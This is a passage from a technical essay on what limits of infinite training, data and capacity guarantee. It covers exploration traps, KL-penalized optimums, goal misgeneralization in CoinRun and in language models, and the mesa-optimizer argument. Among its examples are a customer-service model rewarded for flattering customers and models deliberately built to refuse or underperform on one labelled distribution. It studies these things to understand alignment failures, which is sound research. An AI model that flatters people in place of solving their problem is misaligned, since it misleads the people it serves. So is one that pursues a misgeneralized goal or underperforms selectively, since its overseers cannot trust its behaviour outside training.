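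Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the starting distribution has to cover every state. Mei and colleagues showed that it sometimes does, using a counterexample made of several one-state problems with no way to move between them. If training never starts in one of these problems, the policy there never changes. Mei and colleagues left the question open for some better-connected environments.

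In practice, the condition means that the developer can repeatedly place the agent in any state. This is easy in a simulator, but in a real warehouse someone would have to carry the robot out of the basement.

### A trap, with and without resets

Suppose the robot starts out favouring route A without knowing how much reward each route gives. For simplicity, assume that one try reveals a route's reward. When the robot explores, it picks one of the three routes at random. The table shows the result of endless training, where n is the number of trips from the floor.

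| Resets | Chance of exploring on trip n | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | In the basement, with certainty |
| None | 0.9/n | In the basement, with certainty |
| None | 1/n² | In the basement in about 46% of runs, on route B in 32%, on route A in 21% |
| Back to the floor every 100 steps | 0.9/n | On route B, with certainty |

With a constant 3% exploration rate, each trip carries a 1% risk of route C, so more than 99% of robots have fallen by trip 500. Singh and colleagues recommend schedules like 0.9/n, but their assumption fails here because nothing leads out of the basement. Each robot is still certain to fall eventually, though about 1% would not have fallen after a million trips. With 1/n², the total amount of exploration is finite, so the robot may find B, fall, or never try anything but A, depending on chance.

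Resets restore the conditions of the Q-learning theorem. Watkins and Dayan allow resets because their theorem doesn't require each step of experience to begin where the previous one ended. The robot falls repeatedly during training, learns that C is worth 0, and settles on B.

The optimal policy also depends on how the learning rule treats a reset. Suppose route C gave a reward of 5, and someone carried the robot upstairs after one step in the basement. If the rule ignores the rescue, C has a value of 5 and B is still best at 20. If the rule treats the rescue as an ordinary part of the environment, taking C every time has a value of 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26, so the optimal policy is to keep jumping into the basement. A robot trained that way would do badly in a warehouse where nobody carries it back upstairs.

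Most formal guarantees of low regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally) assume that every mistake is recoverable, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Some definitions of success instead allow traps but don't count falling into one as a failure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a "Heaven or Hell" example. If success is measured only from the agent's present position, an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

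Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it can still achieve. They show that if the true environment offers no way of getting near-maximal reward forever, then for any event, such an agent either brings it about or eventually loses all ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

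The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A robot that already knew about the basement would not need to try route C. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that competent systems approach this kind of optimality, but a poor basis for predicting that they will destroy themselves.

Alternatively, a mentor can do the dangerous exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that at least matches its mentor in the limit while asking for help less and less often. According to Plaut and colleagues, any algorithm must in general either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, both the rate of asking and the regret can fall to zero.

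### Neural networks and changing environments

A table keeps a separate number for each state and action, and each number changes only when the agent visits that state and takes that action. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update for one state can change its choices in others. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

*Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic* (Wagner) examines methods that estimate action values with weighted sums of features, a much simpler approach than a neural network. If such a method always picks the action with the highest estimate, it can cycle between policies forever. Choosing actions with enough randomness makes it settle, but Wagner proved that a substantial class of these methods then cannot settle on an optimal policy unless that policy chooses uniformly at random. Policy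 gradient methods have better guarantees, though generally only of reaching a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

Language model training also cannot meet the condition of trying everything infinitely often. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and no training run could visit each of them even once. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, but training may still work well. Singh and colleagues note that learning without deliberate exploration, which also has no general guarantee, produced the best backgammon program of its time.

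Shrinking step sizes also make the agent slow to adapt when the environment changes. Suppose an agent's average over a million trips puts courier B's punctuality at 90%. If B's true rate drops to 50%, the average will take another million trips with B to fall to courier A's 70%. With a constant step size of 0.01, the expected estimate reaches 70% in 69 trips, but the estimate never stops fluctuating. Fading exploration causes a similar delay. An agent that explores with probability 0.9/n after n visits will, after a million visits, try something random less than once in a million visits, so it could take a very long time to discover that a neglected courier has improved.

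### An environment in which improvement never ends

Training may have no final behaviour to converge to, even in an unchanging environment. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) begins with the example of a student guessing the digits of π. A teacher rewards each correct opening sequence and penalizes each wrong one, and both the reward and the penalty grow with the length of the sequence.

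In the formal version, the agent guesses the opening of a hidden sequence of whole numbers. With one choice of constants, a correct opening of length k adds 2ᵏ to the agent's reward, a wrong one subtracts 2ᵏ⁻¹, and each guess at the next number has a one-in-four chance of being right. An agent that knows the first nine numbers can repeat them and get 512 per step. If it also guesses the tenth, it gains 1,024 a quarter of the time and loses 512 otherwise, for an average loss of 128. But one correct guess doubles the reward it can get on every later step.

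Arumugam and colleagues proved that an agent cannot be optimal here if it always explores or if it permanently stops exploring. For these constants, they conjecture that the best agent over a very long period explores about half the time. Its best known action keeps changing, so it has no final policy to reach.

The result holds only with infinitely many actions and unbounded rewards. If rewards are bounded, some optimal policy eventually stops exploring. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that human satisfaction with a language model's answers might have no upper limit. Even if that is true, rewards are bounded when a developer collects them as ratings from 1 to 10.

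### When the training objective has a different optimum

These results all apply to the objective the developer actually trains, which may include terms besides the reward, commonly a bonus for randomness. Mei and colleagues show that, in a problem with a single state, the optimal policy under this bonus picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is the size of the bonus. Training approaches this policy much faster than it approaches the optimum without the bonus, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/t, but for any fixed τ the two policies differ.

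When training a language model, developers sometimes add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, let π₀(a) be the reference model's probability of giving answer a, r(a) the reward and β the penalty weight. Training then maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π is from π₀. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Now define

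π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting it into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that π* is the only optimum. The bonus for randomness is the special case in which the reference model gives every answer the same probability.

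Suppose a customer-service model can give two replies to a complaint. One solves the problem and earns a reward of 0, while the other only flatters the customer and earns 1. The reference model gives the flattering reply 1% of the time.

| Policy | Solves the problem | Flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 99% | 1% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
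| Optimum without a penalty | 0% | 100% |

With a penalty weight of β = 1, a perfectly trained model gives the lower-scoring reply 97.3% of the time, and further training would not change that. At β = 0.1, it is close to the policy that maximizes reward alone. The optimum also depends on how often the reference model flatters. If the reference model did so only once in a trillion replies, the optimum at β = 0.1 would do so about once in 45 million. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero for any positive β.

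### What this limit guarantees

If the conditions of the table-based theorems hold, endless training leads to optimal choices under the trained objective in the states the agent keeps visiting, but it guarantees nothing about other states. At a constant 3% exploration rate without resets, half the robots fall into the basement before they have tried route B. Their behaviour in the basement is optimal because nothing they do there matters, but if someone carried one of them back upstairs, it would return to route A.

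In states that training has stopped visiting or never reached, a table keeps its last values, while a neural network's choice depends on its inductive bias. Predicting that endless training will make a system act a certain way in a given situation therefore requires evidence that training keeps returning to that situation and that the system keeps trying the alternatives there. The convergence guarantee covers only the agent's behavior, so it doesn't settle whether a converged policy wants reward.

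## Unlimited data, and from which distribution

A developer with unlimited new examples can do better than minimizing the loss on 10,000 recorded replies. If every step uses a fresh example drawn at random from the training distribution, the average step follows the slope of the population loss, which is the quantity the developer wants to lower, and the model has no finite list of examples to memorize.

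How much unlimited data helps depends on the distribution. Suppose the two-weight regression model gets fresh examples in which the two inputs vary independently and the right answer is always their average. Then only the weights (0.5, 0.5) fit, and training with suitable step sizes reaches them from any starting point. But if the two inputs are equal in every example, such as (2, 2) or (0.3, 0.3), training never changes the difference between the weights, no matter how many new examples the model gets, just as when it was trained on (1, 1) repeatedly.

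### Fresh examples compared with repeated ones

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured how much repetition costs in image classification. They trained each network twice, with the same code and the same number of steps. One copy made 100 passes over 50,000 images, while the other saw 5 million different images once each. No real collection of the right kind was large enough, so they generated images resembling CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They then split the test error as follows:

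test error with repetition = test error with fresh data + gap between the two

Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the gap between the two copies was usually small, often within 3% in soft error (the probability a network gives to wrong answers). Differences between architectures on repeated data also carried over to fresh data. A convolutional network, which has assumptions about images built into its structure, did much better on repeated data than a more general network that could represent all the same functions. It had almost the same advantage on fresh data, because it learned faster.

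Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training both copies once the repeating one got fewer than 1% of its training images wrong. After that point, the repeating copy barely changes, while the other continues to improve. In these experiments, the two copies therefore perform similarly for a long time but eventually diverge. A smaller dataset mainly makes them diverge earlier, because the network finishes fitting it sooner.

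The gap was larger with small samples and without data augmentation (random crops and flips that make each repeat look slightly different). It was also large in a linear regression with 1,000 inputs and 20 examples. Even where the errors stayed close, the test losses grew far apart. The repeating network's weights kept growing, as in the logistic example, which made its predictions extremely confident even when they were wrong.

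The two limits also differ when labels are noisy. Suppose 80% of patients whose scans look a certain way are ill. A good enough classifier trained on endless fresh data labels all of them ill and is wrong for 20%. A network that has memorized every training label tends to reproduce the mixture on new scans, labeling about 80% of them ill and the rest healthy, so it is wrong for about 32% (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

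How much repetition hurts a language model depends heavily on the size of the dataset. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports training a model with 336 million parameters on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The model's loss on held-out text reached its minimum of 4.89 after about five passes and had risen to 7.61 by the 32nd. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) compared datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, each repeated 100 times, and found that larger datasets could be repeated more times before the benefit levelled off. Both papers measured loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues' two copies also diverged in loss, so these results do not contradict theirs.

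In all these comparisons, the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, so the results do not cover behaviour elsewhere.

### "Infinite data" in the definition of outer alignment

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used the assumption of unlimited data to separate faults in an objective from faults in what a model learns. In 2020 he defined an objective as outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. An agent is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal it appears to have would not lead to anything people would judge bad or catastrophic. Maximizing paperclips is not outer aligned, because a model that is optimal for it would be unacceptable no matter how much data it was trained on.

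In a footnote, Hubinger explained that perfect training and infinite data mean that the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. For reinforcement learning, he required the model to follow the optimal policy in the MDP it actually experiences. He later clarified that this covers deployment as well as training. The statistician's limit, by contrast, concerns a single distribution. Hubinger assumes that the model never makes a mistake, which is why he also argues that deception disappears in his limit.

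Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a model encounters only a finite number of data points, so memorizing the right answers would be enough. He assumed Hubinger meant every point the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this condition was stronger than he needed, and harder to define because it depends on what might have happened. He needed only the best output for each input the model actually receives.

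Another commenter doubted that this answered Ngo, because memorization always achieves a perfect score, yet a memorized list does not seem intent aligned. If a memorized list is never intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned under the definition.

The difficulty comes from combining a condition on outputs with a condition on goals. Hubinger suggested making "the goal it appears to have" more rigorous by imagining perfect inverse reinforcement learning with infinite data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. A lookup table containing only the inputs it will receive can't supply infinite data, because it has no behaviour on other inputs. Its answers may be harmless, but they are compatible with many goals, some of them terrible.

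Ngo also asked which MDP Hubinger meant, given that the world keeps changing. Hubinger answered that he meant the one in deployment and that changes in the world could be treated as part of a more abstract state. He was more worried that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world. He conceded that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

### One image in two hospitals

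John Wentworth objected that "infinite data" doesn't specify the mix of distributions. Even if the data come from both training and deployment, training might supply 25% of them or 98%, and the best policy could depend on that proportion. The deployment share could also shrink towards zero as the total grows, in which case the limit is whatever policy is optimal in training.

Hubinger replied that the shares matter only in reinforcement learning, where one can specify the MDP the model will encounter. In supervised learning, perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, however rare. Wentworth answered that this works only if identical inputs always have identical labels. He gave the example of predicting cancer from MRI scans. In a finite dataset, the same image will probably never occur twice, so a model can fit every label. In infinite data, images repeat, and some patients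 with a given image have cancer while others do not, because the image doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a patient has cancer.

To put numbers on this, suppose the training data come from a specialist clinic, where 80% of patients with a particular image are ill. The hospital then uses the model for general screening, where 30% of patients with the same image are ill. Assume the image is equally common in both places. If a share s of the pooled data comes from training, the proportion of ill patients among those with this image is

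0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s

This is also the probability estimate with the lowest logistic loss. If the model must answer yes or no, its best answer is the more common label.

| Share of training data | Best estimate that the patient is ill | Best yes-or-no answer | Errors on this image in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Healthy | 30% |
| 25% | 42.5% | Healthy | 30% |
| 40% | 50% | Tie | 30% or 70% |
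| 98% | 79% | Ill | 70% |
| 100% | 80% | Ill | 70% |

The three middle rows all assume unlimited data from both places. At a 25% share, the yes-or-no answer suits deployment, but the probability estimate is still 12.5 points too high. Just above 40%, the model's answer flips and is wrong for most of the screening patients with this image. More data with the same shares would not change these results.

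Adding the name of the hospital department to each input would solve the problem, since the model could then learn 80% for one department and 30% for the other. But it would need labelled examples from both, because a model trained only on data from the clinic would never have seen "screening department" as an input.

Hubinger responded that he *wanted* a definition that gets rid of generalization problems. Wentworth replied that a useful definition has to separate those problems from faults in the objective, and that Hubinger's worked only where generalization problems never arose. Wentworth had suggested judging models on the deployment distribution instead, and in another exchange he accepted as valid a version in which the model is optimal for the deployment MDP. That version fixes the mixture, so the right estimate for the image is 30%. It makes "outer aligned" a coherent description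 of an objective, but it doesn't predict what a model trained at the clinic will do.

Wentworth preferred to count a failure caused by a change of environment as an outer alignment failure, since the training objective rewarded a system that didn't do what people wanted in deployment. Ngo thought this would make nearly every problem an outer alignment failure, because no developer can simulate in training everything that might go wrong. He added that in almost all plausible threat scenarios, the system gains access to capabilities it did not have in training. Their disagreement is partly about terminology. Under either definition, a developer with unlimited training data still has to ask how the deployment inputs relate to that data.

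### Missing, rare and indistinguishable inputs

Some deployment inputs, like the overseas parcels, lie outside the support of the training distribution, so even unlimited data never includes them. Wentworth gave an example from evolution. Contraceptive pills did not exist in the environment in which humans evolved, so a desire for them did not reduce anyone's number of descendants. Selection would not have acted against that desire however many more generations had passed in that environment.

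Unlimited data includes rare inputs infinitely often, so an exactly optimal model handles them correctly if it has the capacity, but a nearly optimal model might not. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese.

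Suppose the total reward in a maze ranges from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best could stop at this one. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss is more than 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved the general result: whenever the share of training mazes with the cheese away from the corner is no larger than the permitted shortfall from the best reward, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. They did not model inductive bias, so the theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often.

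They also proved that a different objective prevents it. An adversary chooses the mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and training minimizes this worst-case shortfall. A policy within 0.01 of the best on this measure is within 0.01 of optimal for any mixture of the available mazes, because otherwise the adversary would have found the mazes where it fails. This works only if the developer can build mazes with the cheese in unusual places and reward the mouse correctly in them. In grid-world tests, current methods based on the idea produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, but still produced it sometimes.

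Inputs that the model cannot tell apart are a separate problem, because they can be common. Even if the clinic and the screening department each supplied the same image a billion times, the model would have to give one answer for both. Wentworth extended this to different images that a learner treats alike because of its built-in biases. More data make the average for such a group more accurate but do not separate its members. To separate them, the developer has to add information to the input or use a model that distinguishes them.

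### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration that a wrong goal can persist despite plentiful data uses CoinRun, a video game designed to test generalization. A character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a program builds each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is arbitrarily large, and an agent given enough levels and training time learns a nearly optimal policy for all of them.

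In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which the agents learned to do reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

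They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, and the agents' skill carried over to the new levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as its example of the problem.

Training on a billion levels instead of a hundred thousand would not have helped, because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same reward in every level the training program could produce. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this condition by defining a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies on all the training distributions. A lemma then states that training in such an environment *may* produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside those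 distributions. It may also produce one that pursues the right goal, since both goals fit the training data equally well.

Success rates can hide the failure. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often in the character's path. The small difference could come from better obstacle avoidance, and the trained agent continued right past coins it had missed.

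In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Nothing in its training had distinguished a colour goal from a shape goal, so the preference came from inductive bias.

The CoinRun agent had no single, consistent substitute for the coin as its goal. Alongside the policy, its training method trains a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through that wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, leaving the position the critic rated highest. The policy behaved as if the goal was to move right, while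 the critic's estimates fitted a goal of reaching the wall, and both goals were compatible with every training level.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the test levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, as in the 2023 baseline, then ignoring it in 2% of levels loses less than 1% of the training reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem allows approximate training to leave a loss that small uncorrected, but that did not happen here.

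An agent can learn to pursue the coin without seeing it in every position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later collected coins placed anywhere. The results in mazes were less encouraging. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Both experiments included test positions outside the training support, so the difference in results again depended on the network and its training.

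A developer who wants to forecast the learned goal therefore needs to know more than the amount of data. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this prediction problem using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments outside its training distribution.

### A language model trained on half of its inputs

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in language models. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of multiple-choice questions. The questions were identical under both labels. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters in equal proportion. Alice answers correctly after label A and refuses after label B, while Bob does the reverse.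 The trained model responded as each character about half the time.

They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Training on B questions instead made the model respond as Bob and had the opposite effect on accuracy. The model could answer the questions in either case, so it had not lost knowledge.

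Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with an idealized model. Let the system be a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and average training reward rᵢ. The weights come from adjustable numbers ηᵢ by the softmax rule, and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Gradient ascent then changes each number at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The weight of every policy with less than the highest reward provably goes to zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight grows relative to the other, because the difference between their numbers grows at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄), where r* is the highest reward. These formulas depend only on rewards on the training distribution. The reinforcement learning stage used 480 prompts, but an endless stream of new A questions would push the weights in the same direction.

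Barzdukas and colleagues caused this failure deliberately, by building the link between good behaviour on A and refusal on B into the model beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often one would arise by itself. They found the same pattern in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also found it when the two distributions were real sets of different questions instead of artificial labels.

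To test what happens when new data keep arriving, they also built a model whose component policies behaved differently on tasks marked with the years 2024 to 2027. Training it on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the underperformance for that year but not for 2027. Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on continued training, which for a model like this one would correct each year's failures only after that year's tasks had begun to arrive.

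## Unlimited model capacity

More data does not help a model that is too limited to use it. In the parcel example, the program with only three permitted cut-offs has an error rate at least 8 percentage points above the best possible rate, however many parcels it is trained on.

Unlimited capacity would remove this approximation error, but the phrase has three meanings. It can mean that the model's family of functions contains the best one, that a neural network has infinitely many units in each layer, or that a system can run any program with as much time and memory as it needs. A table with one entry per kilometre can represent the best rule for parcels, but it cannot run a program. A ten-layer network of infinite width still has only ten layers to work out an answer step by step.

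### Realizability

A problem is realizable for a family of functions if the family contains one that does as well as the best function of any kind. A stricter usage requires a function that makes no errors. If a problem is not realizable, the model may have to treat different situations alike, and which of them it gets right then depends on how often each one occurs.

Suppose a depot uses a policy to choose a courier each morning, based on whether it is snowing. Courier A is on time 95% of the time on dry days but only 20% in snow, while courier B is on time 80% of the time in any weather. The best policy uses A on dry days and B in snow. A policy that can store only one courier's name must use the same courier every day, so it does worse than the best policy either on dry days or in snow.

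| Snowy days | Best single courier | On time | Best policy with room for both | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 87.5% | A when dry, B in snow | 93.5% |
| 20% | Tie | 80% | A when dry, B in snow | 92% |
| 30% | B | 80% | A when dry, B in snow | 90.5% |

With room for both names, the best policy is the same at any share of snowy days between 0% and 100%. With room for only one, the best policy changes when that share passes 20%. If the depot trains the limited policy where 10% of days are snowy, the policy learns to use A every day, and 80% of its deliveries in snow are late, even though training included many snowy days.

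The hospital example required a similar compromise because the two departments' images were identical. Here the inputs differ, but the policy lacks the capacity to use the difference, so adding more information to the input would not help. Evan Hubinger's definition of outer alignment assumes optimal loss on every data point, so it also assumes enough capacity to avoid such compromises.

Extra capacity also creates new ties. A third entry, for hail, could hold either name if it never hails in training.

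### Two limits for an infinitely wide network

Making a network infinitely wide does not determine what it learns. Take a network with a single input x and one hidden layer of n units:

output = s · [v₁φ(u₁x) + v₂φ(u₂x) + … + vₙφ(uₙx)]

Here φ is a fixed curve, and the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as random numbers of roughly size 1. The values φ(uᵢx) are the network's features, its internal description of the input. The factor s has to shrink as n grows, or the output would grow without bound.

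One choice is to multiply the output by s = 1/√n, where n is the number of units, and use a constant learning rate. With a million units, s is 0.001, so the slope of the output with respect to each weight is about 0.001, and a training step moves each weight by about that much. Multiplying by s reduces the effect of each movement on the output to about 0.000001, but a million of these effects add up to a change of about 1. The output therefore changes by a normal amount while each feature barely changes. At infinite width, the features stay exactly as they were before training.

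The other choice is s = 1/n with a learning rate proportional to n. The slope is now a millionth, but the learning rate is a million times larger, so each weight moves by about 1. The output again changes by a normal amount, and this time the features change too.

| | Kernel or "lazy" limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor s | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate | Constant | Proportional to n |
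| Output before training | Random | Zero |
| Change in each feature | Shrinks to zero as 1/√n | Stays about the same size |

In the kernel limit, a training step on input xₜ changes the output for any other input x according to

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − η K(x, xₜ) ℓₜ

where ℓₜ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The kernel K(x, xₜ) measures how similarly the untrained network responds to the two inputs, and training never changes it.

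This can determine what a network learns from ambiguous data. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes mazes in which every door is red, so an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to seek red things instead. Suppose K is 1 between a red door and itself, 0.8 between a red door and a red box, and 0.2 between a red door and a blue door. If a network starts with outputs of zero and trains on the red door until its output there is 1, its output will be 0.8 for the red box and 0.2 for the blue door. More training on the red door cannot change this ranking.

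Suppose the developer first trains the network to name shapes in many colours, then replaces its final layer and trains it on red doors. The earlier training can make the network represent the two doors more similarly in the feature-learning limit, but it has no effect on the result in the kernel limit. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call this a fatal weakness of the kernel theory as a model of practical networks, because so much of modern AI relies on pretraining.

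Yang and Hu considered every way of scaling a network's initial weights, multipliers and learning rate by powers of its width. Some choices make the numbers inside the network grow without bound as the width increases, and with others, training doesn't change the network's function. They proved that every remaining choice leads either to changing features or to the kernel formula, but never to both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions. It holds the number of training steps fixed while the width grows, so it doesn't cover taking training to its limit first and then increasing the width. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) and *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extend the theory to other architectures, including transformers, and to optimizers such as Adam.

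They also computed both limits for word analogies and for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples, two tasks that depend on learning good features. The feature-learning limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks, whose performance approached that of the feature-learning limit as they grew wider. In plots of the internal representations of American cities and states, feature learning separated the cities from the states, while the kernel limit's representations were essentially random.

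Under a common default scaling, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the network's width, to keep training stable. As n goes to infinity, this gives the kernel limit, in which the network does not learn features. Finite networks with this scaling do learn features, so a forecaster who models one by letting its width go to infinity will wrongly leave out feature learning.

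Lazy training does not require enormous width either. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace it to a choice of scale that makes the network behave like its straight-line approximation around the initial weights w₀:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

*Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) notes that this generally holds only while the weights stay close to their initial values. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks did worse in this regime, and they consider it unlikely to explain why neural networks succeed at difficult tasks.

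The distinction affects predictions about goals. In the kernel limit, the trained network's output is its initial output plus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. It is hard to see how training could build a planning procedure inside such a network, because its features stay at their random initial values. An argument that training creates internal planners therefore depends on a limit in which the features change.

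### The compression argument for mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one the developer used in training, as with an agent that plans routes to red objects. One of their arguments for expecting mesa-optimizers is about compression:

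1. Some tasks require a very complex policy.
2. Training generally favours less complex models.
3. Other things being equal, training will therefore favour a compressed version of the complex policy.
4. A search procedure with an objective is a highly compressed version of the policy it produces, because the model stores only how to find good actions instead of the actions themselves.
5. Training on such tasks therefore favours mesa-optimizers.

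One example is a model trained on a single long maze. The model could store every turn or a general method for finding a path. Storing each turn takes 2 bits, since there are four possible directions. If a path-finding program takes 4,000 bits, it is shorter than the list of turns for any path of more than 2,000 steps. Training that looked for the shortest program might then produce a model that can solve all mazes, even though it was trained on only one.

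How much space compression saves depends on the task. For a path of 20 steps, the list takes 40 bits, which is much shorter than the program. Hubinger and colleagues point out that chess and Go have a vast number of positions, but one general strategy, search guided by rules of thumb, works for all of them. A classifier trained on random noise, by contrast, is unlikely to gain anything from compression.

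### The lookup-table objection

If capacity is unlimited and nothing favours simplicity, a model does not need to compress. It could store the best answer to every input in a table and achieve the best possible reward without searching or having any objective.

Even for small tasks, such tables are large. Suppose a model sees a record of a robot's last 20 moves, each in one of four directions, and must choose the next one. There are 4²⁰ possible records, or about 1.1 trillion. At 2 bits per answer, the table takes up about 275 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. For 30 moves it would take about 288 million gigabytes, and for 100 moves it would need more entries than there are atoms in the Earth. A finite model would have to find some regularity in the larger tasks. (In a fixed maze with a fixed start and no randomness, though, 20 entries are enough for a 20-step path, because the robot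 never needs the rest.)

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a table that learns each output independently "will never be a mesa-optimizer". They say that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, but a footnote limits this claim to reasonable computational constraints.

In this account, capacity has two opposing effects. A larger model can represent more algorithms, including more search procedures, so training is more likely to be able to find one. But a small model's size limits the complexity of the functions it can represent, which forces training to look for a compact policy that performs as well as possible. Unlimited capacity makes search procedures available but removes this reason for training to favor them. The argument that training favors search then depends entirely on training having some other preference for simplicity.

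They have a second argument, based on the variety of situations a model faces. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It spends f(x) of them on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in every situation, and divides the rest between the N situations. Training then picks the x that maximizes

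(P − f(x))/N + x

As the number of situations N grows, direct tuning is spread more thinly and search becomes more attractive. Suppose f(x) = x². For N = 10, the best x is 5. With a training budget of P = 1,000 bits, tuning then supplies 97.5 bits per situation and search supplies 5. Raising P to 1,000,000 increases tuning to almost 100,000 bits per situation but leaves search at 5. If N and P are both 1,000, however, the whole budget goes into search. This argument for mesa-optimizers therefore requires the variety of situations to be large compared with the amount of training, and it weakens if training continues forever in a fixed set of situations.

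### Whether training prefers compact solutions anyway

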